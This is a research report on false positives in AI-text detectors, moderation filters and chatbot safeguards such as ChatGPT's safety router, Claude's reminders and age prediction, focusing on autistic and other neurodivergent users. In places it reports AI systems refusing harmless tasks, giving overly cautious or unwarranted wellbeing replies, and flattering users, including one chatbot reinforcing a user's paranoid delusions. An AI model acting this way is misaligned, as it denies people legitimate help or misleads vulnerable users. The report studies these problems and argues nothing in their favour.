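Other detectors are language models that developers train on labelled examples of human and machine text. The developers do not choose which features the detector uses, so it is hard to know why it flagged a text. A third method is to prompt a general-purpose model to classify the text. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of detectors, the instructions for GPT-4o-mini listed numbered sections, "safe generalisations" and phrases such as "it is important" as signs of AI, although many students learn to write essays this way.

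### Why formulaic human prose gets flagged

A sound test would compare how likely a text is to come from a machine with how likely it is to come from a person:

Λ = p(text | AI) / p(text | human)

People and machines are both likely to write a stock phrase from a cover letter, so the ratio of the machine probability to the human probability is close to 1, and the phrase doesn't show which of them wrote it. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that simple predictability scores in effect use only the machine probability. They therefore count the phrase as evidence of a machine, however often people write it.

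Trained detectors have a similar weakness in Smirnov's experiments, because training mostly amplifies a measure of typicality already in the underlying language model. One detector rated the median formal essay by native English speakers 99.5% likely to be AI, but the median machine text generated at a high *temperature*, a setting that produces less predictable words, only about 10% likely. Another detector, which anyone can download, flagged 56% of the formal essays at a threshold meant to flag only 1% of human texts.

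Smirnov also found that correcting the grammar of essays by non-native speakers, without changing their content, raised their AI scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, two methods that adjust for how predictable a passage would normally be, did not rank formal human prose as more machine-like than informal prose. But among 56 deployed detectors, Smirnov found none that both treated formal writers fairly and reliably recognised text from unfamiliar models.

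The implications of this for autistic writers are unclear. Chambers and Kelley note that diagnostic guides describe autistic language as formal, rigid and repetitive, which would make it easy to predict. Other research describes odd phrasing and invented words, which would make the language harder to predict.

### Posts from autism forums

Chambers and Kelley collected Reddit posts written between 2010 and 2024. They drew a "likely-autistic" group from thirteen forums for autistic people and a "general-Reddit" group from twelve popular forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. They kept one post per user and dropped those under 1,000 characters. They also removed general-Reddit posts that mentioned autism or whose authors appeared in the autism forums, and tried to filter out posts by relatives of autistic people.

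The study tested 59,947 posts with a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise the output of GPT-2, an early language model. The detector flagged 1.9% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.5% of the general ones. After adjusting for length, perplexity, burstiness and other features, the odds ratio was 1.25.

The posts from autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the experiment with the 33,216 posts that were longer than 300 words, cutting each to that length. The detector flagged 1.7% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.2% of the general ones, and the adjusted odds ratio rose to 1.50. In absolute terms, the difference was about five extra flags per thousand posts.

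Perplexity and burstiness did not explain the gap. Both were slightly higher in the posts from autism forums, which should have made those posts look more human. Once all the posts were the same length, neither measure had a significant effect on the detector's scores.

Predictability could still be part of the cause. Smirnov found that trained detectors respond to how typical a text is according to their own internal model, and that perplexity calculated by a separate model is a poor substitute. In those tests, too, this separate measure made no difference once texts had the same length. Chambers and Kelley's data cannot settle the question, because they measured perplexity only with a separate model.

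A bigger problem is that the study used forums as a stand-in for diagnoses. Some people in the autism forums are not autistic, and some in the general forums are. If these errors are random, the real gap is larger than the measured one, as Chambers and Kelley suspect. But the two groups also wrote about different topics, and the study widened this difference by removing every general post that mentioned autism. Posts about diagnosis or sensory overload share a vocabulary, and the detector may have reacted to that. The gap could therefore come partly or wholly from what people wrote about rather than how they wrote.

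AI could also have written some of the posts, although this seems unlikely to explain most of the flags. In the second experiment, the detector flagged posts from before 2020, which people almost certainly wrote themselves, more often than later ones.

The detector was designed for a model from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about newer products. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried one other free tool, but its scores were identical, which suggests that it runs the same detector. However, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh text, includes the old detector among widely downloaded ones that an institution could use today.

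Measuring a difference between two low error rates takes a lot of text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1.2% and 1.7%, a study needs about 9,000 writers in each group if each supplies one text. Researchers can find that many on Reddit, but a university that recruits volunteers with confirmed diagnoses probably can't. Researchers could use far fewer writers if they compared the detectors' scores instead of counting flags.

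### Writers of English as a second language

The best-known evidence of bias in detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of detection, reports that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and that 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. The same detectors were almost perfectly accurate on essays by American eighth-graders, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

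When Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT replace the learners' word choices with more native-sounding ones, the false positive rate fell to 11.6%. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised their false positive rate. These results seem to conflict with Smirnov's finding that better grammar raises AI scores, but predictability could explain both findings, because richer vocabulary makes a text harder to predict and corrected grammar makes it easier.

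Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, disputed that its product has this bias. According to Chambers and Kelley, it reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims, and Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* (2024) reports that Turnitin declined to make its service available for testing.

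Later research on other detectors found a weaker version of the bias. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students. Most flagged English learners more often, but usually by a small margin. More accurate detectors tended to show less bias overall. A detector that did no better than chance at telling human from machine text scored learners' essays 0.18 higher on average than other students', while the difference for Desklib, the most accurate, was 0.001. A review of detectors in education, *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), concludes that a carefully developed detector need not disadvantage non-native speakers.

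These studies are about language background, though people sometimes cite them as evidence about neurodivergence. *AI Concerns for the Neurodivergent*, a web page by Student Discipline Defense for accused students, says a Stanford study confirmed that detectors are more likely to flag neurodivergent students. The page appears to mean the study by Liang and colleagues, who worked at Stanford but did not test neurodivergent writers. The cause they proposed, a limited range of words, may not apply to the many autistic people who have large vocabularies and write in their first language.

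### The same documents before and after editing

When a study compares groups, the groups may have written about different subjects. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing each document with an edited version of itself. They used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers from the editing company Wordvice, where Jeong works. Company policy let the human editors use AI only to catch mechanical errors.

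The 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022 predate the spread of ChatGPT, so any flag is almost certainly a mistake. Seven of the 13 detectors wrongly flagged these percentages of them:

| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| RADAR | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| LastDE+ | 19.9 | 27.3 |
| MAGE | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Binoculars | 0.0 | 0.1 |

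The same edits made some detectors more likely to flag a text and others less likely. For most detectors, heavier editing went with a larger shift in score. The overall rates depend heavily on the cut-off, because the researchers converted every detector's output to a common scale and applied the same cut-off to all of them. A detector that flags everything could do better with a different cut-off. The differences between the two columns are more informative than the overall rates, although the paper's tables give different figures for some of these differences.

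The RoBERTa detector in this study comes from the same 2019 OpenAI release as the one Chambers and Kelley used, though it may be a different version. It flagged 93% of these manuscripts but under 2% of the Reddit posts, so a false positive rate measured on one kind of writing can be useless for another. The 1.7% rate for posts from autism forums is therefore not an estimate for autistic students' essays, where the gap between groups could be larger, smaller or reversed.

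Even trivial changes can affect a detector's verdict. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had language models write Russian texts on the same tasks with differently worded instructions. Changing the wording lowered the texts' scores on three measures of machine-likeness and raised them on a fourth. In one case, deleting the emphasis markers without changing any words turned a confident verdict of "machine" into "human".

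Many disabled students get help with their writing. A tutor's edits could raise or lower a student's risk of being accused of using AI, depending on which detector the university uses. Comparing autistic and non-autistic students without recording such help would confuse the effects of autism with those of tutoring.

### Essays by students with disabilities

The nearest test of newer detectors looked at disability in general. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, gave four detectors essays from an American collection that records whether each student has a disability. It does not separate autism, ADHD or dyslexia from other disabilities. The researchers report how many essays each detector correctly recognised as human, which implies that three of the detectors wrongly flagged these percentages:

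| Detector | Students with a disability | Students without |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 19 | 16 |
| RADAR | 35 | 34 |
| ZipPy | 74 | 85 |

Desklib flagged disabled students' essays slightly more often than other students' essays, while ZipPy flagged them considerably less often. The fourth detector, E5, flagged 81% of disabled students' essays and 63% of the others according to one of the paper's tables, but another table implies the reverse. Two rows appear to be swapped.

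Basu and colleagues work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which has its own AI detector. They tested only freely available detectors, and commercial ones may be better. Kirichenko cites an audit of four detectors in which open systems flagged up to 78% of human texts as machine-written. When the auditors capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, only one commercial product could still detect machine writing.

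Turnitin puts its false positive rate for whole documents below 1%, but the rate may differ for neurodivergent students. In the AI Incident Database's excerpt from the Bloomberg article, a Turnitin vice-president says the company deliberately includes extra data from underrepresented groups. However, it does not train specifically on neurodivergent students' writing, and has no access to the medical histories it would need to check for a difference.

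Small error rates also add up over many essays. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and its mistakes are independent, a student who submits 40 such essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. At 1.5%, the chance is 45%. But the mistakes are probably not independent, because people tend to keep the same style from one essay to the next. A few students might then be flagged repeatedly while most are never flagged. This pattern would be expected if a detector reacted badly to certain ways of writing, but it can't be seen in an average false positive rate.

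### Orion Newby's essay

Orion Newby, who is autistic, enrolled at Adelphi University in New York in 2024. He joined Bridges, a support programme that charges extra for tutoring and other help. In November, he submitted a history essay he had worked on with a Bridges tutor. After Turnitin scored the essay as 100% AI-generated, the professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI.

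Newby denied it, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university upheld the accusation and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second offence could have led to expulsion.

According to the newspaper Newsday, Oelze told the court that he had not treated Turnitin's score as conclusive. He thought the essay was too advanced for a first-year student, left out required details and cited works he had not assigned. He also objected to phrases such as "apostolic journeys". Oelze said Newby had admitted using Grammarly, but Newby said he had only mentioned grammatical help from his tutors. Newby's mother described going through essays with him "over and over, sentence by sentence".

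Newby sued under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging decisions by institutions, in the state's Supreme Court in Nassau County, which is a trial court. On 28 January 2026, the judge annulled the university's finding and ordered it to clear Newby's record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber, 2026).

A court that reviews a private university's discipline in this way considers only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. Marber found that Adelphi had done both. After the first ruling against Newby, Oelze told him by e-mail that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and suggested that Newby reply that AI had not written the essay. Marber concluded that this e-mail undermined the accusation. The university had also ignored the results from the other two detectors and had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice.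 The official who made the original decision also ruled on the appeal.

Marber did not decide whether Turnitin is accurate, whether Adelphi discriminated against a disabled student, or who wrote the essay. A student might therefore lose a similar case if the university had followed its own rules and had firmer evidence.

The case shows that detectors can produce opposite results for the same essay, and that an accusation can be very hard to undo. The family spent a six-figure sum on legal costs, according to Newsday. The case cannot show that autism caused Turnitin's score, because the tutoring might have affected it too. Newby also has ADHD and a language processing disorder, either of which might affect his writing. One case also cannot show how often such mistakes happen or whether they are more common for autistic students.

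Removing the detector would not necessarily have protected Newby, since Oelze also relied on his own impression of the essay. When Stowe and colleagues asked three experts to tell human essays from machine ones, the experts were right between 45% and 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. They showed no significant bias against the groups in the study, but the study did not test for bias against disabled writers. Chambers and Kelley mention an autistic professor who was accused of using AI because of their e-mails.

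### Toxicity and misuse filters

Moderation filters screen text for insults, threats or dangerous requests. In principle, they could misread a blunt autistic writer as hostile. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019), a research agenda, suggested that classifiers may also misjudge autistic people's emotional state or personality, because autistic people may express emotion differently in writing. It raised this as a risk to investigate and did not test it.

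The closest evidence concerns what people mention rather than how they write. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson and colleagues (2020) inserted references to disabled people into otherwise identical sentences. These references tended to raise the sentences' toxicity scores, even when they used terms that language guides recommend. People who often write about being disabled would therefore face more false alarms, although the filter has no information about whether they are disabled.

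Moderation filters can also flag descriptions of mistreatment. In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans and machines* (2024), Lee and colleagues found that five moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged posts in which people described experiencing racism. A filter might likewise flag a message in which an autistic person repeats a bully's insult to ask for advice. Human users also disproportionately flagged the posts about racism, so human review may not correct the error.

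Filters can also miss abuse of disabled people. Phutane and colleagues (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, asked AI models and disabled people to judge 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people. The models rated the comments as less toxic than the disabled participants did, and judged ableism (prejudice against disabled people) inconsistently. A filter that makes both kinds of error could let an insult through and then block the target's account of it.

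None of these three studies compared harmless messages by autistic and non-autistic writers, so they cannot show whether bluntness itself raises a score. A fair test would score a message such as "Maximum paracetamol dose in 24 hours. Number only." with and without courtesies. If both versions were flagged, the subject would be enough to explain the result. If only the blunt version was flagged, the style would be responsible. The test would then need repeating with the classifiers used inside chat products, which may behave differently from the filters in these studies.

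## Deployed systems: distress routing, wellbeing reminders and age prediction

The classifiers inside chat products are harder to test than public filters, because they run on private conversations and outsiders see only some of their effects. ChatGPT has a *safety router*, which passes certain messages to a more cautious model, and a system that estimates whether an account holder is under 18. Claude users may see a crisis banner when a classifier detects talk of self-harm, and Anthropic sends Claude reminders during long conversations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a false positive rate for any of these systems, and nobody appears to have compared how often they affect neurodivergent and neurotypical users.

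### Why the companies added them

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* describes two other cases that became public around the same time. A 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions, and a 29-year-old woman asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to kill herself, but it did not alert anyone, which a human therapist would have had to do.

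Such conversations are a tiny share of the total but involve many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the three groups overlap.

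An earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in only 27% of more than 1,000 test conversations about mental health. An update raised the figure to 92%. OpenAI deployed it on 3 October, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so neither figure describes everyday use.

Neurodivergent people may need this protection as much as anyone, particularly given reports of delusion risks among autistic users, so a system that never interrupted them would not necessarily serve them better.

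### OpenAI's safety router

In early September 2025, OpenAI said it would begin sending some conversations with signs of "acute distress" to reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently. By the end of the month, it was testing this routing more widely, on conversations that "touch on sensitive and emotional topics", according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced by Willison (2025). heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch.

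A user who had chosen GPT-4o might therefore get one reply from GPT-5 and the next from GPT-4o. Turley said that the router evaluated each message separately, that a switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

OpenAI's announcements describe no way to contest a switch or turn the router off. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many paying subscribers objected. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, one user asked whether the company planned an opt-out. Support staff had told the user that the switching was part of a safety test, but the user suspected a bug.

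OpenAI confirmed in October 2025 that it was rerouting sensitive conversations. Its later account of how ChatGPT handles distress, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), doesn't mention the router, so it is unclear whether the router still works as Turley described. It says that a model now writes *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. With these notes, ChatGPT can recognise that an ordinary-looking question follows a worrying one from another day.

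In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, this improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases about harming others. More context could also prevent mistakes, for instance by showing that a user always writes abruptly. But the notes are meant to record risk, and an error in one could affect later chats. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations. The announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct them.

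OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made ordinary chats worse, and found no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. This result is reassuring for the average user, but it would not reveal a problem confined to a small group, and OpenAI reports no separate results for any group.

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announces an optional feature that lets adults nominate someone for OpenAI to alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. A trained reviewer checks every case before an alert goes out, and the alert includes no chat text. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not always reflect what the user is experiencing.

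### Claude's crisis banner and long-conversation reminder

Anthropic runs a small model on Claude.ai conversations to detect possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, a banner appears with helplines and other sources of human support. Showing the banner to a novelist writing about suicide is therefore not a false positive by Anthropic's definition. The user can continue the conversation and tell Anthropic if the banner was unwarranted.

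Anthropic's published error rates are for its models, not this classifier. On harmless test requests about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.075% and Haiku 4.5 refused none. These were single synthetic messages, and Anthropic ran the test without the system prompt that ordinary users get. The low refusal rate evidently does not carry over to other kinds of request, since in Yildirim's study the same three models refused many harmless multi-step tasks even without a user bio.

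The long-conversation reminder has a cruder trigger, the length of the conversation. In 2025, some users could read its text in Claude's visible reasoning. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes passages that told Claude not to open with praise, to point out flaws in dubious theories, and to avoid reinforcing beliefs that might reflect mania, psychosis or dissociation. Fitzgerald considers this dehumanising surveillance, and quotes a user whose long conversations all turned into discussions of the reminder. The essay is an opinion piece and includes no figures on how many people had this experience.

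Anthropic has good reason to worry about long conversations. It had newer models continue old conversations, including some in which the assistant had become too agreeable. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and testers sometimes found its pushback excessive. A user attached to a theory might need that pushback, or might know the subject well and find it insulting.

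The reminder was still in use in November 2026. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, tells Claude to follow it when relevant and otherwise continue normally. The prompt doesn't include the reminder's text, so the wording may have changed since Fitzgerald quoted it. The instruction to look out for mania and psychosis is also in the system prompt, so it applies from the first message.

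Claude's other instructions offer some protection against misjudgement, but how much depends on the model. The most cautious is the September prompt for Fable 5.1, in which Anthropic tells Claude to avoid claims about a user's mental state. The Opus 5 prompt rules out diagnosing users but lacks this broader rule, and the wellbeing section of Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) has neither. All three keep the rule protecting reasonable disagreement, which should help a user who argues a point at length.

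Claude is also supposed to raise its concerns openly, so a misread user can at least reply. However, the prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 include an instruction to avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation" when raising them, so a user who wants to know which message caused concern may not get an answer.

Some misfires are more comic than harmful. Noqta (2026), a technology site, reports that Claude has told users at 8:30 in the morning to get some rest, and that an Anthropic employee called the habit "a bit of a character tic". The site blames the wellbeing instructions and the long-conversation reminder, but does not show that they are the cause.

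Removing the instructions would have drawbacks. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at handling discussions of suicide and self-harm, and dealt with this largely by updating the system prompt. Anthropic then tested the successor, Mythos 5.1, and again found that the prompt's safety instructions improved how the model handled harm. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

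Anthropic does publish a rate for a different router, which moves some Fable conversations on subjects such as cybersecurity to Opus 5. It says the router steps in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catches harmless requests. The rate covers all interventions, so users can't tell from it how many were mistakes.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced on 20 January that ChatGPT would estimate whether each account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, usage patterns and the owner's stated age. When the evidence is incomplete or uncertain, the account gets the more restricted version. OpenAI accepts that some adults will lose access to adult features as a result.

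OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds general conversation topics to the signals used to predict age. A prediction can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may suddenly be switched to *ChatGPT for Teens*. This version, launched in August 2026, restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play, graphic violence and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things.

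Its study support also guides students towards solutions instead of supplying them, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). An adult whom ChatGPT takes for a teenager might therefore be guided through a problem when they wanted a plain answer. The help page has no information on how often this happens.

Age prediction has the clearest appeal route of these safeguards. OpenAI notifies users whose accounts it has moved to the teen version, and adults can then verify their age with Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona may require a live selfie, a government identity document or both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only the date of birth or age estimate. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

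According to the help page, only some users can verify their age in advance, depending on their account, and a fault on mobile phones shows the option even to users who cannot use it. If a new prediction moves adults into the teen version, they can verify at any time. Users can also e-mail OpenAI to object to how it uses their data for age prediction.

Some users find the appeal process intrusive. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes one who threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie, and another who called the feature a way to force people to upload selfies. The article reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teen version, but gives no count. OpenAI acknowledges that the system is "not perfect" but publishes no error rate. The number of successful appeals can't be used to calculate one, because it leaves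 out adults who refused to verify or never noticed the restrictions.

Safeguards can also do too little. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* adds that parents were not getting the warnings they expected. These findings concern teenagers already using the teen version, so they do not show that ChatGPT's age estimates are too lenient. But they make it harder to argue that OpenAI should simply intervene less.

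### Signals that might mislead the systems

It is plausible that neurodivergent users set off these safeguards more often than others, but this is a hypothesis. No published data test it. It rests on signals that could have several explanations:

| Signal | Safeguard it might affect | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong or emotional wording | Safety router | Plain speech, or venting in order to calm down |
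| A very long conversation | Claude's reminder, ChatGPT's suggestions to take a break | Absorption in an intense interest |
| Preferring a chatbot to people | ChatGPT's training on emotional reliance | Finding it easier to write than to talk |
| Activity late at night | Age prediction | Insomnia or shift work |
| Topics popular with teenagers | Age prediction | A lifelong interest in games or cartoons |

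Curtness alone is unlikely to trigger distress routing, because most people write to assistants without courtesies and a router that treated this as distress would switch models constantly. Emphatic wording is a more likely trigger. A user who writes that a change of office layout is "unbearable" may mean it literally without being in danger.

The reminder in long conversations is different because it does not depend on who the user is. If autistic users or people with ADHD have more long conversations, they will encounter it more often, but the system misjudges them only if Claude, influenced by the reminder, then mistakes detailed enthusiasm for mania.

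OpenAI's example shows how a preference might be mistaken for a symptom. A user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to the good things people offer, not to replace them, and asks what makes these conversations easier. For an autistic adult who finds writing less tiring than talking, the question is sensible, but the reassurance may be irrelevant.

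OpenAI tries to separate healthy use from exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The distinction is reasonable, but applying it requires facts about a person's life that may never appear in the chat.

TechRadar infers that late-night use could make OpenAI's age prediction mistake adults for minors. OpenAI confirms that it considers the time of day, but does not say which hours suggest a younger user. Other signals could have the opposite effect. For example, an autistic adult with an old account and a keen interest in pensions might look more adult than average.

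### Complaints and the GPT-4o survey

Some neurodivergent users say the safeguards have harmed them. In November 2025, OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit and received more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical. The news site The Decoder reports that users criticized the router for reacting to complaints about work, emotional remarks without suicidal intent and fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games. Neurodivergent users said they got overly cautious replies to neutral statements, and one asked, "Why is your company discriminating against mentally ill & neurodivergent users?"

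The Decoder also points out that this forum attracts unusually engaged users, while most people never choose a model. Those people would be less likely to notice a switch or object to one. The comments are good evidence that some users felt misjudged, but they can't show how many did, or whether neurotypical users felt this less often.

Duchesne and Xu (2025), in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, tried to quantify the harm. They recruited through the hashtag #keep4o, used by people campaigning to preserve GPT-4o, and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. After removing people who failed the checks, they had 645 respondents, including 78 autistic users of GPT-4o. Both researchers disclose that they belong to the campaign and rely on GPT-4o.

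The most relevant question, put to current users, was whether they had avoided GPT-4o in a difficult moment because of the router. Among the 256 respondents with a disability, illness or mental health condition, 55.1% said they had lost necessary support at a critical moment, compared with 35.2% of the 165 other respondents. The report's summary wrongly describes this as a comparison between people who benefited more from GPT-4o as an aid and those who benefited less.

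Because respondents chose to take part, neither percentage is a usable estimate for ChatGPT users in general. Self-selection may also have widened the gap, since an "accessibility impacts survey" would appeal most to disabled people with something to report. If the gap is real, one possible explanation is that people with health conditions have more difficult moments and turn to ChatGPT more often during them. Losing support also does not mean that the router was wrong, because some of these people may have been in the kind of distress that OpenAI built it for.

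The survey doesn't report router results separately for autistic respondents. About 90% of them said GPT-4o worked as a "cognitive bridge", meaning a predictable partner that helped them process information and manage interactions. But the question's only positive options were "significantly" and "essentially", so anyone who benefited mildly had to overstate the benefit or deny it. When asked how GPT-4o reduced the burden of masking, 87% chose being able to communicate naturally without "translating".

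In a February 2026 follow-up of 110 disabled respondents who used GPT-4o as an aid, 93% said that OpenAI's safeguards misrepresented helpful conversations as harmful. Only 3% said the safeguards had led them to contact other people. Nearly all said they would have signed a waiver to avoid the router. The respondents were the most committed users in a sample recruited through a campaign, and half of those invited did not respond.

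Duchesne and Xu argue that OpenAI cannot distinguish harmful dependence from healthy use of GPT-4o as a disability aid. Users may find this hard too. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support and were not selected for neurodivergence. Participants valued talking at any hour without judgement, often because therapy was too expensive. They also described dependency and one-sided validation, but kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks. A chatbot may therefore also have harmed people who report in a survey that it helped them.

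Vecchione and colleagues criticise safeguards for focusing on acute crises and overlooking reliance that grows over weeks. On this view, a router that classifies single messages can interrupt someone who is only venting and still miss a slow decline. OpenAI's safety summaries address part of this problem, but only for self-harm and harm to others.

### How many flags would be wrong?

In a footnote to its estimates, OpenAI says that it must tolerate some false positives to detect enough of the real cases, which are rare. It doesn't say how many false positives it tolerates.

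Suppose that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. For a million users, the numbers are:

- Correct flags: 1,000,000 × 0.0007 × 0.90 = 630
- False flags: 1,000,000 × 0.9993 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about 6% of the flagged users would show the signs the classifier is meant to detect. The classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.06% for half its flags to be correct while still detecting 90% of the users who show those signs.

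Now suppose that 5% of users write in ways that the classifier tends to misread, so that their false positive rate is 3% while everyone else's stays at 1%. If the signs are equally common in both groups, this 5% would receive

(0.05 × 0.03) / (0.05 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 14%

of the false flags. That is about 1,500 people out of 11,000. Most of the wrongly flagged users would still be outside the group, so a company that looked only at the total might never notice the difference.

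Only the 0.07% comes from OpenAI, and it is an uncertain estimate based on imperfect detection. The 90%, 1%, 5% and 3% are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. The example also doesn't describe the safety router, which responds to a much wider range of emotional topics.

The company could make the classifier stricter. If it caught 60% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users (again, assumed figures), false flags would fall from 10,000 to about 1,000, but missed cases would rise from 70 to 280. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a flag does. Showing 10,000 unnecessary helpline banners may be acceptable if it means reaching more people in crisis, but sending 10,000 mistaken alerts to relatives would be much harder to justify. That is presumably why OpenAI has a person review each alert first.

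## Interviews, surveys and post analyses: what autistic and ADHD users report

Autistic people mostly report on AI assistants' ordinary answers, not on alerts or routers, and much of what they say is favourable. Many find assistants less judgemental than the people around them. They complain about three things that are easy to confuse: answers in a style that does not suit them, wrong assumptions about them, and pressure to mask. Far fewer studies have included people with ADHD, and almost none have compared neurodivergent users with anyone else.

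### GPT-4 and a disguised human adviser

Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It’s the only thing I can trust*, had 11 autistic adults put their own questions about communication at work to two chatbots. "Paprika" was GPT-4, and "Pepper" was a graduate student typing replies. The researchers told participants that both were automated, so that they could criticise either one without worrying about hurting somebody. Each participant had two conversations with each chatbot and rated every conversation from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

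| Quality | GPT-4 | Graduate student |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| Understanding of the user | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Willingness to use it in future | 6.00 | 4.35 |
| Dependability | 5.55 | 4.40 |

Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 overall. GPT-4 had answered the first six faster and at greater length than the student, so Jang and colleagues delayed its replies and matched their length to the student's for the other five. The gap in helpfulness ratings then grew from 1.0 points to 2.2, because these five rated the student lower. So speed and length don't seem to explain the preference, although five people is a very small sample.

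Participants most often praised the layout. Numbered lists made the advice easier to follow and made some participants feel that GPT-4 had understood the question. Four liked its conversational tone, including phrases such as "Certainly!", which made them feel their questions were welcome. So at least some autistic users like the warm default tone that others find tiresome.

Participants thought both advisers were machines, so their ratings reflect the answers themselves rather than relief at avoiding a person. The student had only three years of work experience, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 compares with a good mentor. But many participants had no good mentor. Five said they had nobody to turn to for this kind of help, and one had stopped asking her husband because his reactions hurt her.

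Jang and colleagues then showed the conversations to a counsellor who runs a job-training programme for autistic students. She often found GPT-4's advice similar to her own, but thought much of it assumed a neurotypical reader. For example, GPT-4 told one participant to be approachable and start a casual conversation, without explaining what "approachable" means. It also tended to assume that a difficult meeting would go well, which could leave a user not knowing what to do if their supervisor refused a request.

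The participants judged the advice before they could try it at work, so their approval doesn't show that it would have helped. The counsellor's verdict is limited too, because practitioners in her position must usually encourage some conformity to workplace expectations, as Jang and colleagues point out, and not every autistic worker wants that from an adviser.

### Less judgemental than people

People express the same appreciation in Reddit posts, where no researcher is asking. Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, collected discussions of AI chatbots from 61 Reddit communities between November 2022 and January 2024. They kept the 27 communities about autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia, and analysed 1,653 posts, comments and replies by hand.

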